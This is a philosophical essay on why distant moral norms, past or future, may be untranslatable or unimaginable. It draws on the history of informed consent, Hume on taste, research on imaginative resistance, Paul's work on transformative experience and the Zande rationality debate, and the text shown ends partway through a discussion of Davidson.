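# Why the morals of a distant future may be hard to imagine or explain

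## Four ways a moral norm can be out of reach

Some changes in moral outlook are so large that people on either side may be unable to explain their practices to each other. Philosophers have mostly studied this difficulty in past and distant societies. They have asked how a modern reader should take the morals of an ancient poem, whether an anthropologist can translate another people's moral words, and whether anyone can judge a way of life that nobody could now adopt. The difficulty also applies to the future. People centuries from now may blame, excuse and honour one another for reasons that nobody alive today could state, and that few people today would understand even if someone from that time came back to explain them.

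A moral norm is a rule of conduct that a group treats as binding and enforces by blame, guilt or punishment. A value is something people consider worth having or protecting, such as health or liberty. People obey or break norms, whereas they weigh values against each other. A norm can be out of an outsider's reach in at least four ways, and much bad argument about moral difference comes from confusing them. A single invented case is enough to show how they differ.

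### A physician in the year 1200

Suppose a present-day doctor could visit a learned physician in Salerno, a centre of medical teaching in southern Italy, around 1200, and tried to explain informed consent to him. She tells him that before any serious treatment, a doctor must describe what she means to do, what could go wrong and what else the patient might try. The doctor must then wait for an answer and stop if the patient says no.

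The physician would have no trouble following the procedure. Healers and patients in medieval Italy struck formal bargains, several of which Pomata prints in *Contracting a Cure*. In Genoa in 1244, one Rogerio de Bruch promised Bosso, a wool carder, that within a month and a half he would be able to feed himself, cut bread, put on shoes, and walk and speak much better than before. Bosso promised to pay seven lire on recovery and to give up fruit, beef, pasta and cabbage. If the cure failed, he owed nothing. The visitor is trying to explain the patient's authority over his own body, but the physician might think the visitor's rule is meant to protect the surgeon. According to the biographical study *Henry De Mondeville, the Man and His Writings*, the law in the time of Mondeville, a French surgeon who wrote about a century after the Genoa contract, held surgeons answerable for their results,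 and they made patients promise to do them no harm if an operation failed.

Modern informed consent lets patients refuse treatment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, it is impermissible to perform a substantial intervention on a competent adult without her consent, unless someone else is in grave danger. This holds even if the intervention would help her, her physicians recommend it, and she repeatedly consented before changing her mind. A Jehovah's Witness of sound mind may refuse a blood transfusion on religious grounds, and her doctors must accept the refusal even if the transfusion would save her life.

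Little in a medieval physician's training would prepare him for the idea that a patient must consent to treatment. Encyclopedia.com's history of the doctrine, *Informed Consent*, finds almost no serious thought about consent or self-determination in ancient, medieval or early modern medical ethics. The term dates from an American court decision of 1957. Medieval writers did discuss what to tell the sick, but as part of managing the case. A twelfth-century treatise from Salerno, quoted in *Medical Ethics, History of Europe*, advises the physician to promise the patient a cure, with God's help, and then to tell the servants on the way out that the man is gravely ill. If the patient lives, the physician gets more credit, and if he dies, the servants will testify that the physician expected it. Later manuals for confessors discuss a rich miser who refuses to hire a physician. The physician must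 treat him anyway, free of charge, or he is indirectly killing him, but he may sue for the fee if the miser recovers. The rule leaves little room for the idea that the decision might be the miser's, although he presumably objects to the fee rather than the treatment, which makes the case an imperfect example.

So the visitor tries a definition: the patient has a right to decide. When the physician asks why, she can draw on the seven kinds of justification that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists, including protection, trust, autonomy and self-ownership. He accepts protection at once, because the Hippocratic oath already bound physicians to keep the sick from harm. But protection cannot support a veto in the transfusion case, where honouring the refusal harms the patient. Autonomy and self-ownership might support it, but he lacks both notions. She will have to explain them too, and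 her explanations will depend on related notions, such as personal integrity and freedom from domination. She may also find that she cannot fully explain the norm to herself. Present practice forbids doctors to force an operation on a competent patient who refuses it out of a simple misunderstanding, although a decision based on a mistake is hardly autonomous.

A physician who knew any church lawyers already had the concepts of "a right" and "consent". *From Natural Law to Human Rights* (Porter, 1999) follows the historian Brian Tierney in rejecting the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's claim that no ancient or medieval language had an expression for "a right" until about 1400. People in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries argued constantly about the rights of groups and individuals, using the Latin word *ius*. *The Idea of Natural Rights* (Tierney, 2004) quotes a church lawyer who,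 just before 1200, equated a bishop-elect's power of administering with a right, and it points to a new emphasis in the same period on individual consent in marriage.

He lacked the narrower idea that a sick person, simply as a person, has a power over his own treatment that medical knowledge cannot override. The visitor could partly explain it using ideas from his own society. Church lawyers held that a bishop might have a duty to grant a dispensation even though the petitioner had no right to insist on it. She could tell him that he treats the sick man like that petitioner, but that where she comes from the sick man may insist. It is hard to know how much would remain unexplained after a month of such conversations.

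### Four failures

Suppose the conversation breaks down all the same. It could do so in any of these ways:

1. The physician cannot imagine being moved by the norm. He can repeat it, but he cannot picture himself beside a man he could save, feeling that it would be wrong to save him.
2. He lacks the concept. This is a conceptual gap: one group has a moral concept that another group lacks and cannot state in its existing words.
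3. He has the concepts of autonomy and health, but there is no common measure for ranking them. In the case before him neither outranks the other, and they are not exactly equal either.
4. He and the visitor share no standard for saying who is right. He cites Galen and the Church, she cites the interests and authority of the individual, and neither accepts the other's court of appeal.

Philosophers usually divide evaluative concepts into thin and thick (Vayrynen 2016, *Thick Ethical Concepts*), and the conceptual gap can remain even when someone has the thin ones. A thin concept, such as right, good or ought, evaluates while describing almost nothing, whereas a thick concept, such as cruel, tactful or courageous, does both. The physician has the thin concepts, or something near them, so he can understand the sentence "It is wrong to treat a man who refuses," but he has trouble applying it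 to new cases. Examining a patient's testicles for cancer without his agreement is a serious violation, while studying a mole on his cheek from across a desk may be no violation at all, although both examinations look for cancer and neither interferes much with the patient's plans. Someone with a working concept of bodily violation sees the difference immediately, but someone with only the verdict "wrong" has to learn the cases one by one. Philosophers still dispute whether an outsider can learn the pattern without sharing the concerns behind it.

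Each of the four failures can occur alone. A medical student today can accept every argument for a patient's right to refuse treatment and still be unable to imagine herself withholding a blood transfusion while a woman who refused it dies. Her failure is only one of imagination, since she understands the concepts, ranks the values as her teachers do, and agrees with them about how to settle the question.

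Imagination and concepts are the hardest pair to separate, since people cannot imagine being moved by a norm in terms they don't have. But they can feel wronged before they can describe the wrong. A patient who wakes to find that the surgeon has cut more than she agreed to can feel wronged before she has a word for it. She may rank the values involved and settle moral questions just as her grandchildren will, but she lacks the concept of that wrong.

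Nor does a missing concept bring a missing ranking with it. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, a general council of the Catholic Church, ordered physicians to have their patients call a priest before anything else, and forbade them to recommend sinful cures, because the soul is "far more precious than the body". That is a perfectly definite order of priority, from a world without the patient's veto. A modern hospital ethics committee can be in the opposite position. Suppose a patient refuses a safe and urgent operation that would prevent a moderate disability, he has misunderstood a medical fact, and there is no time to put him right. A member of the committee may understand both values, feel the pull of each, and conclude that neither respecting the refusal nor preventing the disability is better, and that they do not come out level. (Philosophers test for this by asking whether a small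 improvement to one option would settle the matter.)

People can even agree on a moral verdict without sharing a standard for reaching it. A Jehovah's Witness and a secular lawyer may both hold that doctors must not give a patient a transfusion she has refused. They understand each other, they both put her refusal above her survival, and each can imagine caring about what the other cares about. But the Witness bases the verdict on Scripture, while the lawyer bases it on the patient's right over her body. If they disagreed about a new case, neither would accept the other's way of deciding it.

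### Two meanings of "incommensurable"

Writers on moral difference often call two moralities incommensurable, a word that can easily mislead. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, sorts its uses into two clusters. One comes from the philosophers of science Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend, for whom two theories are incommensurable when their concepts overlap too little. For example, Aristotle explained a rock's rolling downhill by the purpose of its matter, whereas Newtonian physics explains it by gravitational force. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories*, Kuhn's later work held that translation fails between small sets of terms whose definitions depend on one another. Autonomy, self-ownership and the right to decide look very much like such a set. In morals, this kind of incommensurability amounts to a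 conceptual gap.

The other cluster concerns values, where "incommensurable" is a term about measurement. It goes back to the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the diagonal of a square in terms of its side, even though the diagonal is longer. Chang argues that one value can likewise be better than another even if they share no common unit. The bishops of 1215, for example, ranked the soul above the body without a unit for measuring the soul. Chang would reserve "incommensurable" for the lack of a common unit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* uses it more strictly, for two things when neither is better and they are not equally good. Only this stricter relation rules out a ranking, and "no common measure" is a plainer name for it.

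Anyone who slides between translation and measurement can build an argument that looks much stronger than it is:

1. The morality of 1200 and the morality of today are incommensurable.
2. When two things are incommensurable, neither is better than the other.
3. So neither morality is better than the other.

The first premise is plausible if it means that some moral words of each period have no good translation in the other's language. The second is true only if the word means that there is no common measure, and on that reading the first premise assumes the conclusion. Moreover, a person has to understand both values to find that they have no common measure, so the physician's bafflement at autonomy is no evidence that autonomy and health cannot be ranked. Likewise, finding good Latin for "autonomy" does not show anyone how to weigh it against a life.

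The philosophy index PhilPapers also records a use of the word in the philosophy of science, where it means that rival theories share no standards of evaluation. The word can therefore refer to three of the four failures.

### Ordinary disagreement

Most moral disagreements involve none of these four. Thomas Percival and his friend the Rev. Thomas Gisborne, for example, disagreed about whether a physician may deceive a patient, though each understood exactly what the other was claiming. Percival, whose *Medical Ethics* of 1803 shaped British and American medicine for over a century, held that a patient's right to the truth is "suspended, and even annihilated" when the truth might kill him. Gisborne held that a physician must never represent the danger as less than he believes it to be.

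Other disagreements rest on different beliefs about the facts. Medieval physicians told dying patients that they would recover, partly because they thought that hearing the truth would destroy the patients' hope and hasten their death. The council of 1215 put the priest before the physician partly because it held that sin sometimes causes illness, so confession would help the medicine work. A modern doctor who believed these things might well do the same without changing her moral principles. A medieval physician's conduct is therefore evidence of a different morality only where his medical beliefs don't explain it.

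Present-day alternatives to informed consent call for the same caution. Some writers defend a model, which they present as Confucian, in which the family makes a patient's medical decisions. They argue partly that relatives know the patient well and that several people are less likely to err than one. An individualist can assess that argument by her own standards and may even find it good. The two sides would run out of shared standards only if the defender held that the family's authority needs no such support.

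It can be hard to tell which of these explains a particular case. In a 1960s study reported in the history *Informed Consent*, 30 percent of the physicians surveyed thought it ethically proper to perform a mastectomy when the patient had signed only the hospital's general admission form. The term "informed consent" was already in use by then. Some of these doctors may have lacked the concept, and others may have had it and rejected it. The figure could also reflect a disagreement about facts, since some physicians who attacked the doctrine in print in the early 1970s predicted that frightened patients would refuse surgery they needed.

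### The case of the future

An inquirer can check her guesses about the physician of 1200 against the treatises, contracts and decrees that he and his contemporaries left. Tierney was able to correct MacIntyre by reading such texts. Guesses about a living society are easier to check, because she can stay for years, ask questions, and hear people laugh when she misuses a word. The people of the future have left no texts and can't answer questions, so she has no such way to discover that a guess about their morals is wrong.

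People living now are also in the physician's position relative to the distant future, and no visitor will come to explain the concepts they lack. The physician did not sense that anything was missing from his ethics, because people who lack a concept do not notice its absence.

Yet people do influence successors they cannot consult. Around 1190, church lawyers trying to make sense of inconsistent passages in their law books began to define *ius naturale*, or natural right, as a power inherent in persons. Tierney argues that this definition was a source of the later doctrine of natural rights, though he insists that nothing about the outcome was inevitable. The lawyers thus helped lead later generations to think in terms of such rights. People today are also shaping how their successors will think, through their laws, their institutions and the upbringing of their children, and they cannot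 ask those successors what they think of the result.

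## 1757 to the present: readers who resist another age's morals

Nobody can read poems from the distant future, but old poems, such as Homer's, give some idea of what it is like to meet an unfamiliar morality with nobody there to explain it. In *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume noticed that readers of such poems forgive some differences easily and others hardly at all.

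In his essay, Hume argued that some judgments of art are better than others, and he took the joint verdict of experienced and unprejudiced critics as the standard. An unprejudiced critic has to put himself in the place of the author's intended audience. If he judges an ancient speech by the manners of his own country, he "rashly condemns what seemed admirable" to the people who heard it.

Hume tolerates much that is foreign in old poetry, but not vice. He thinks only a reader of false delicacy would mind that princesses in ancient poems fetch water from the spring and kings cook their own dinners. He also thinks mistaken beliefs do a poem little harm. Critics must overlook all the absurdities of pagan theology, he writes, and posterity will owe its forefathers the same indulgence. But when a poet describes vicious conduct without marking it as blameworthy, Hume counts this as a real deformity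 in the poem: "I cannot, nor is it proper I should, enter into such sentiments." He can excuse the poet on account of the age, but he can't enjoy the work. He also saw that a shared moral vocabulary can hide moral differences between ages. Everyone praises prudence, because the word itself implies praise, yet Homer's prudent Ulysses lies far more than the French writer Fénelon would have allowed.

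Hume gives separate reasons why a reader cannot share the morals of another age and why it would not be proper to do so. The first is that long custom settles our feelings of approval and blame, so changing them takes "a very violent effort". Speculative opinions change all the time, even between father and son, and a reader needs only "a certain turn of thought or imagination" to enter into an old one. The second reason is what a reader owes to his own convictions. A man who is confident that his moral standard is right guards it jealously and won't corrupt his feelings to oblige a writer.

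Hume's appeal to habit is psychologically plausible. His appeal to confidence is weaker, because readers in every age are confident. He opens the essay by observing that people call whatever departs from their own taste barbarous, then find others calling them the same, with "an equal assurance on all sides". Many readers today will resist the essay itself when they reach its contemptuous remarks about the Koran, to which Hume gives no sign of expecting an objection.

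### Can't or won't

In 1994, Richard Moran gave the name "imaginative resistance" to the difficulty readers have in accepting, even within a story, that a repugnant act is right. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance*, Moran's example was a version of *Macbeth* in which Duncan's murder happens as Shakespeare wrote it, but is unfortunate only because it interferes with Macbeth's sleep. In *Morals in Fiction and Fictional Morality* (1994), the philosopher Kendall Walton answered Moran with a plainer case, in which a story's narrator states that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby because, "after all, it was a girl". Readers who accept magic rings in a story don't accept this. They decide that the narrator has vile opinions and go on thinking that Giselda did wrong, even within the story.

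Readers resist medieval medicine less than they resist another age's morals. Walton describes a medieval storyteller whose character recovers after a bloodletting, and he thinks a modern reader may well accept that the treatment works in the story, because the tale could otherwise lose its point. So a modern reader of a tale from Salerno might accept the physician's remedies but still object if the narrator praised him for lying to dying patients.

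Readers might refuse even to imagine a moral view because pretending can turn into believing. Walton imagines picking a cricket team by tossing a coin and pretending to want it to win, until by the end of the season he really does. But he thinks this explains only a little, because people resist even when their convictions are in no danger. He also describes a man lost in the woods who knows from his compass where north is, although a different direction still feels like north. If the man walks without thinking, he may go the wrong way. Similarly, imagining a repugnant outlook from the inside could leave a reader's convictions alone but disturb the instincts she acts on. This risk defends Hume's "nor is it proper" better than confidence in one's own morals does. But a slave-owner could have given the same reason for not finishing *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, so it doesn't show that the reader's instincts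 are good.

Walton suspects that readers are unable to imagine Giselda's act as right. Whether an act is right depends on other facts about it, and he doubts that people can imagine this dependence working differently from the way they think it does. Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, argues that readers could imagine the act as right but are unwilling to. She takes her opponents to reason that the claim is unimaginable because it is impossible, and she answers with a story in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven. Readers can follow the story by attending to one part at a time, so she argues that impossibility can't be what stops them from imagining Giselda's act as right.

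Her own explanation is that readers take things away from realistic fiction as well as bringing things to it. Someone who reads a novel about doctors may come away knowing more about thyroid disease. Giselda's narrator seems to be offering an opinion about real girls, and readers don't want to take it away with them. (Walton denies that he ever held the view Gendler attacks.)

Weatherson (2004), in *Morality, Fiction, and Possibility*, distinguished what is true in a story from what the reader imagines. In his example, Jack and Jill stand arguing in the fast lane of a motorway. A driver, Craig, shoots them for holding up the traffic, other cars drive over the bodies, and the narrator remarks that Craig did the right thing because the pair should have argued somewhere else. A reader can easily picture the gun and the cars but won't accept that the shooting was right, even in the story.

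Weatherson's explanation is that an author can't decide everything that is true in a story. Some claims are true only because of more basic facts, so once the author has settled who shot whom and why, he can't also decide whether it was right. The same limit applies outside morals, since an author can't turn an ordinary knife into a television by calling it one.

Other philosophers think that all these examples lack context. Stock, in *Resisting imaginative resistance*, holds that readers can't imagine Giselda was right because they can't think of circumstances in which the narrator's claim would make sense. The killing looks different if every girl in Giselda's town faces unspeakable slavery. Weatherson answers that such stories carry an unspoken "that's all", so Giselda had no reason beyond the baby being a girl. That seems right about Giselda, because her author can stipulate it, but nobody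 can stipulate it about a real society. Someone who hears of a single strange norm from a distant people has heard only their moral judgment, and usually doesn't know what else is true there.

A reader may also need time to adjust to an unfamiliar story. Liao and Gendler, in *The Problem of Imaginative Resistance*, count a reader's difficulty as resistance only if it persists. A character who washes into the world on a tide of tears may confuse someone reading a magical realist novel, but the confusion passes once the reader learns the story's rules.

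Some recent work explains resistance by both inability ("can't") and unwillingness ("won't"). Lonigro (2024), in *Towards a Two-Level Account of Imaginative Resistance*, distinguishes difficulty in processing what a story describes from difficulty in endorsing an attitude towards it, even in imagination. The physician of 1200 might have had both difficulties with informed consent. Without the concept of a patient's authority over treatment, he would struggle to follow a story about a doctor who respects a patient's refusal. Once he had the concept, he might still be unwilling to take the doctor's side. Emine Hande Tuna, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, argues that reactions fall on a spectrum between inability and unwillingness.

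### Experiments on readers

Philosophers at first argued about this resistance mostly from their own reactions. Todd (2009), in *Imaginability, Morality, and Fictional Truth*, denied that there was a genuine puzzle and suggested that people who believe in objective moral facts may be especially prone to resistance. Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014), in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, asked other readers about their reactions.

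In their first study, 107 University of Michigan undergraduates read a short tale in the style of a Greek myth. Hippolytos loves Larisa and tricks her into eating a mint leaf that binds her to him for eternity, and Zeus declares this just. The students rated, from 1 to 7, whether the trick was morally right in the world of the story and how easily they could imagine that it was. Those who personally disagreed with Zeus tended to give lower ratings on both questions (correlations of 0.50 and 0.39). A subgroup of 33 also rated their familiarity with Greek mythology, and those who were more familiar with it tended to give higher ratings on both questions (0.52 and 0.54). Knowing the myths may have made the students more tolerant, or tolerant students may enjoy myths, and a correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

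In the second study, an experiment, thirty people read two versions of one plot, in which the world is dark, a religious leader announces that the youngest girl must die to bring back the light, and a mother reluctantly hands over her newborn. One version was an Aztec creation myth, and the other was a police story from Texas in 2010. Participants rated their agreement, again from 1 to 7, that the mother did the right thing in the world of the story. The average was 4.17 for the Aztec mother and 3.03 for the Texan. They agreed in both cases that the mother *believed* she was doing right (5.93 and 5.60).

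Liao and colleagues conclude that genre changes which moral claims readers accept. The effect in their experiment was large, but the myth's score of 4.17 is barely above the midpoint of the scale, so many readers of the myth remained unpersuaded. A referee pointed out that the stories also differ in time and place, and Liao and colleagues reply that setting is part of genre. *Imaginative Resistance, Narrative Engagement, Genre* (Liao 2016) argues further that genre can free the imagination from real-world norms, which would help anyone writing stories set in future societies.

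A simpler possibility is that, in a creation myth, the sacrifice really does renew the sun. The mother would then save everyone, and a reader could approve of her without changing any moral principle. The difference would be about facts, like the belief of the bishops of 1215 that sin can cause illness, and Hume said that readers accept such differences easily.

Kim, Kneer and Stuart, in *The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, tested whether evaluative claims are harder to imagine than false factual ones. They kept 845 of 1,216 participants, each of whom read one of 24 short scenarios. Half the scenarios made evaluative claims and half factual ones, in versions running from mild to extreme. In one, Picasso's greatest student leaves behind a single canvas, painted entirely in the yellow of the McDonald's arches. Different versions describe it as anything from somewhat beautiful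 to one of the most beautiful works ever made. Participants rated whether the claim was true in the fiction, how hard it was to imagine, and how weird it was, meaning how unusual, surprising and unlike the actual world.

| Seven-point ratings in Kim and colleagues (higher means more resistance) | Evaluative claims | Factual claims |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to accept the claim as true in the story | 4.48 | 2.89 |
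| Difficulty of imagining it | 4.56 | 3.95 |

Weirdness alone accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in difficulty, and adding the type of claim explained only another 2 per cent. For truth in the story, weirdness accounted for 6 per cent and the type of claim for a further 13.

These results support Weatherson's separation of the two questions. They also partly support Hume, whose contrast holds much more for what readers will grant than for what they can imagine. But only one of the three evaluative scenarios was about morals (the others were about humour and beauty), so the averages may not describe moral norms well. Still, a norm from the distant future would almost certainly strike people now as unusual, surprising and unlike anything they know. The finding about weirdness implies that they would have trouble imagining it for that reason alone, even if it were an excellent norm.

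Black and Barnes (2017), in *Measuring the unimaginable*, developed a questionnaire that measures how strongly a person resists fictional worlds with deviant moralities. Kim and colleagues report that Black and Barnes found this resistance varies a good deal between people, and that those who are more sensitive to disgust and more afraid of moral contagion tend to resist more. If two people hear about the same norm and only one recoils, the difference may lie in how easily each feels disgust.

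### Missing experience

A reader may be willing to imagine another way of life but never have lived through anything like it. The American philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't assign a value to some experiences before having them. This is a problem for the standard theory of rational choice, in which a person multiplies each possible outcome's probability by its value, adds up the results for each option, and picks the option with the highest total. Someone who has never tasted a durian, a pungent Asian fruit, can't learn from a description what it tastes like. Having a first child is similar on a far larger scale, and it also changes what the parent cares about.

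In Paul's best-known example, a woman is offered the chance to become a vampire. All her friends have accepted and love it, and they tell her that no human can understand what it is like. If the value of being a vampire depends on what it is like, she can't work out that value beforehand, so she can't choose by the standard method. Paul suggests that she instead ask whether she wants to discover what that life would be like.

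The main reply is that other people's experience can supply the missing value. Richard Pettigrew, in *Transformative Experience and Decision Theory* (2015), treats the value as one more thing about which a person can be uncertain. Suppose a woman judges from surveys and her friends' reports that there is a 70 per cent chance that parenthood would be worth 10 to her, and a 30 per cent chance that it would be worth −5. Its expected value is then

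0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5

and she can compare this with the value of remaining childless, although she still doesn't know what parenthood feels like. Elizabeth Harman, in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony* (2015), likewise argues that a person can learn which choice is better from those who have already made it.

Paul answers that surveys describe people in general, when the woman wants to know about herself, and that if she let surveys decide, she would stop choosing from her own point of view. Relying on other parents' reports still seems good enough for the choice to have a child, because she can look for parents who resemble her, and taking advice is an ordinary part of making up one's own mind. The vampires' reports are harder to rely on, because the bite may have caused their enthusiasm.

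The reply cannot be used for the distant future, because it depends on witnesses and nobody has lived under the norms of the year 3500. People often mispredict even their own values a few years ahead. If there were such a witness, a sceptic could say that she approves of her society's norms only because she grew up with them. But the sceptic grew up with his norms too, so the objection applies equally to him.

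Paul's argument concerns only what a life would be worth to the person living it. People also want to know how a norm affects others, and an outsider can often judge that without having lived under it. People who have never owned a slave, for example, can see what is wrong with slavery.

### Recoiling from a future norm

If the witness does arrive and describes one of her society's norms, a present-day listener who recoils may still have understood it. A reader has to understand what Giselda's narrator is claiming in order to find him vile, and the participants who refused to say that the Texan mother did right had no trouble saying what she believed. A listener who lacked the concept would more likely be puzzled, as the physician was by the patient's right to decide.

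Whether the recoil shows that the norm is wrong depends on how reliably readers recoil from what is wrong, and they make errors in both directions. Adriana Clavel-Vazquez, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, points out that audiences come round to wicked men, such as Walter White in *Breaking Bad*, much more readily than to wicked women, such as Amy Dunne in *Gone Girl*, which she attributes to sexist bias. Bradford Skow gives an example of the opposite error, a failure to recoil. In the children's novel *My Side of the Mountain*, a fourteen-year-old runs away to live alone in the wild. Months later his father finds him, admires his hollow tree and goes home the next day without him. Skow saw nothing wrong with this when he first read it, and he suspects that most readers would call it bad parenting only if prompted to think about it.

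Two explanations of resistance would account for errors like these. In *A Sensibilist Explanation of Imaginative Resistance*, Franzén develops Hume's idea that readers' own feelings play a part, and holds that their actual feelings govern how they use words like "right", even within a fiction. Adam Green argued in 2024 that people resist most strongly where their community treats a question as closed. On either account, a listener's resistance is good evidence about her feelings or about which questions her community treats as closed, but much poorer evidence about the norm.

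Readers are right to recoil from Giselda's story, as Hume could reply, but they can also explain that the killing was wrong because a girl's life matters as much as a boy's. That reason holds whether or not anyone recoils. A listener who recoils from a future norm should look for such a reason, and she should ask the witness what else is true in the future society before deciding that she has found one. The physician of 1200 might well have recoiled from a doctor who stood by while a patient died after refusing treatment. A historian could learn a good deal about medical ethics in Salerno from his reaction, but almost nothing about whether the patient had the right to refuse.

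## 1937 to 1983: whether a way of thinking can be beyond translation

Readers who recoil from Giselda's narrator know what he means because he speaks their language, but an anthropologist among strangers has to work out what people mean before she can accept or reject it. Between the 1930s and the 1980s, philosophers argued about whether the attempt to understand could ever fail completely. Much of the debate was about the Azande, a people of central Africa, and a book about them by the British anthropologist Edward Evans-Pritchard, *Witchcraft, Oracles and Magic among the Azande* (1937).

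### The poison oracle

The Azande saw witchcraft as an ordinary nuisance. They expected people to fall ill, and took illness to mean that a witch was at work. Evans-Pritchard found that witchcraft made them angry rather than awestruck. But they didn't blame witches for everything. Dennis and Rooke write in *Zande magic and the Dawkins delusion* that the Azande considered a farmer or hunter who failed through lack of skill incompetent, and didn't accept witchcraft as an excuse for adultery.

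A man who suspected a neighbour of bewitching him could consult the poison oracle. The operator announced which answer a fowl's death would mean, then gave the fowl a poison called *benge* and asked a yes-or-no question. He checked the answer on a second fowl, which had to meet the opposite fate to confirm it. Mounce (1973), in *Understanding a Primitive Society*, gives the example of a man who thinks Ndoruma has put bad medicine on his roof. If the first fowl dies, the answer is yes. The operator then asks whether the oracle spoke truly, and the second fowl must live for the answer to be yes. A batch of poison that killed every bird, or none, could therefore never confirm an accusation. Evans-Pritchard kept a supply of the poison for his own household and neighbours, and found the oracle "as satisfactory a way of running my home and affairs as any other" (quoted in Dennis and Rooke).

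What puzzled him was the belief that witchcraft runs in families. The Azande thought of it as a substance in the belly, which a man passed to his sons and a woman to her daughters. Relatives could open a dead man's belly to look for it. But the men of a Zande clan are all related through the male line, so the guilt of one seems to be the guilt of all:

1. One man in the clan is a witch.
2. A man is a witch if his father was one, and only then.
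3. All the men of the clan descend, through men, from the same forefather.
4. So every man in the clan is a witch.

By the same reasoning, one autopsy that found no sign of witchcraft would clear the whole clan. Autopsies with different results would show that the same men both were and were not witches.

Evans-Pritchard reported that the Azande saw the sense of this argument but did not accept the conclusion. In practice they regarded only a known witch's close kin on his father's side as witches, and a family could save its name by declaring the man a bastard. Evans-Pritchard thought the contradiction didn't trouble them because they had no theoretical interest in the subject and nothing in daily life forced them to confront it.

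He did not think they were bad reasoners. A potter whose pot breaks in the firing looks for grit in the clay, and a sick man asks the oracle who bewitched him. He held that both are thinking logically, but only the potter is thinking scientifically, because the potter's premise agrees with the facts, whereas witches do not exist.

### Winch's defence of the Azande

The English philosopher Peter Winch objected to that last step in 1964, in an essay whose title Mounce later borrowed. To say that science agrees with reality and magic does not, Evans-Pritchard needed a notion of reality independent of both, but Winch argued that he had used the one that belongs to science. Winch drew on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy to argue that people learn the difference between real and unreal as they learn to speak, and that they draw it differently in different parts of life, so that a believer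 who talks of God's reality is not offering a hypothesis in physics.

Winch thought the contradiction about clans came from the same mistake. The contradiction would matter if the Azande were building a theory of witchcraft, but they were not. He thought the person who misunderstood was the European, "obsessed with pressing Zande thought where it would not naturally go". He suggested that magic might be a way of coming to terms with the fact that crops fail and people die whatever anyone does. The rites gave people a way to deal with resentment and revenge and go on living with their neighbours.

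Winch rejected the view that whatever a people believes is true for them, although his position can sound like it. Lukes (2000), in *Different cultures, different rationalities?*, points out that Winch insisted that people must be able to check their ideas against something independent, and that an outsider can understand a way of thinking only if it meets some demand for consistency. But the outsider has to learn from the life around her what counts as consistent. Winch also said that birth, death and sexual relations give all human societies something in common.

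Mounce thinks Winch was right that science need not be the measure of everything, but wrong about the oracle. If the verdicts were never meant as statements of fact, a false one should not have bothered anybody. Yet the Azande took trouble to explain failures away, saying that the *benge* was bad, the operator was unclean, or sorcery had interfered. They also checked the verdict with a second fowl, for the same reason that people double-check a witness who may be lying. Mounce contrasts this with a scene in Tolstoy where people aren't trying to find anything out. Cornered tribesmen in the Caucasus sing a death lament and tie themselves together before the Russian cavalry charges.

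Suppose someone sticks a pin through the eye of a drawing of his mother, and soon afterwards she begins to go blind. Mounce thinks few people could avoid feeling for a moment that they had caused it, so he doesn't conclude that the Azande were peculiar.

Mounce's objection is convincing about the oracle, but it doesn't refute Winch's point about the clans. The Azande checked accusations against individuals with some care but didn't check the guilt of whole clans. People elsewhere also reject conclusions that seem to follow from what they accept. Most would agree that taking one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, yet they don't conclude that a single grain is a heap.

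*Beyond Reason*, an essay from the School of Oriental and African Studies in London, says of the whole debate, "Rarely has so much been written by so many on so little evidence". In *Patterns of Thought in Africa and the West* (1993), Robin Horton, who wrote on African religion, similarly faults Winch's philosophical critics for not looking closely enough at the ethnography Winch used.

### Standards that nobody can lack

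Winch was partly answering Alasdair MacIntyre, who had argued in 1962 that when a society takes certain standards to be rational, the explanation begins with the fact that they *are* rational. MacIntyre also had an objection to Winch's earlier book, *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958). People sometimes find that their own standards give no clear answer to a problem, and they start to criticise the standards. If each way of life sets its own standards of sense, it is hard to see how they could do this. Yet the church lawyers who redefined *ius naturale* did just this, and no visiting European had to press the contradictions in their law books for them. (MacIntyre himself later moved closer to Winch, as *Beyond Reason* notes, and worked out a theory of how moral traditions change.)

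Lukes replied to Winch in 1967 that some standards depend on context while others must be the same everywhere. Context determines, for example, which beliefs may go together and what counts as a good reason for holding one. But Lukes argued that any people with a language must distinguish true from false and draw inferences, since otherwise an outsider would have no grounds for saying that they had beliefs.

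Winch had already accepted a demand for consistency, so he and Lukes were closer than the tone of the debate suggests. Shared logic also helps an outsider very little with morals. The physician of Salerno could see that "doctors must obey a valid refusal, and this refusal is valid" implies that the doctor must obey, but he could not tell a valid refusal from an invalid one. Two peoples can reason equally well, each from concepts the other lacks, so the harder question is whether their concepts can differ so much that translation fails.

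### Davidson's argument against conceptual schemes

In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), the American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that it made no sense to say that different peoples or periods see the world through different conceptual schemes, or frameworks of concepts. One of his targets was Thomas Kuhn, who had written in 1962 that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution practise their trades in different worlds.

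According to Wang's (2009) *On Davidson's Refutation of Conceptual Schemes and Conceptual Relativism*, Davidson's argument begins by tying conceptual schemes to languages. If speakers can translate two languages into each other, the languages express the same scheme. A different scheme therefore requires a failure of translation, either total or partial.

Davidson first considers a total failure of translation. If explorers met creatures whose elaborate noises nobody could translate, he asks, what reason would the explorers have to call the noises a language? A defender of conceptual schemes might say that the noises organise the creatures' experience, or fit it. Davidson thinks the first answer makes no sense. A person can organise a closet by arranging the shoes and shirts in it, but nobody could organise a closet without arranging anything inside it. If the creatures' experience contains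 separate things for a language to arrange, such as losing a button or stubbing a toe, their language will be much like ours.

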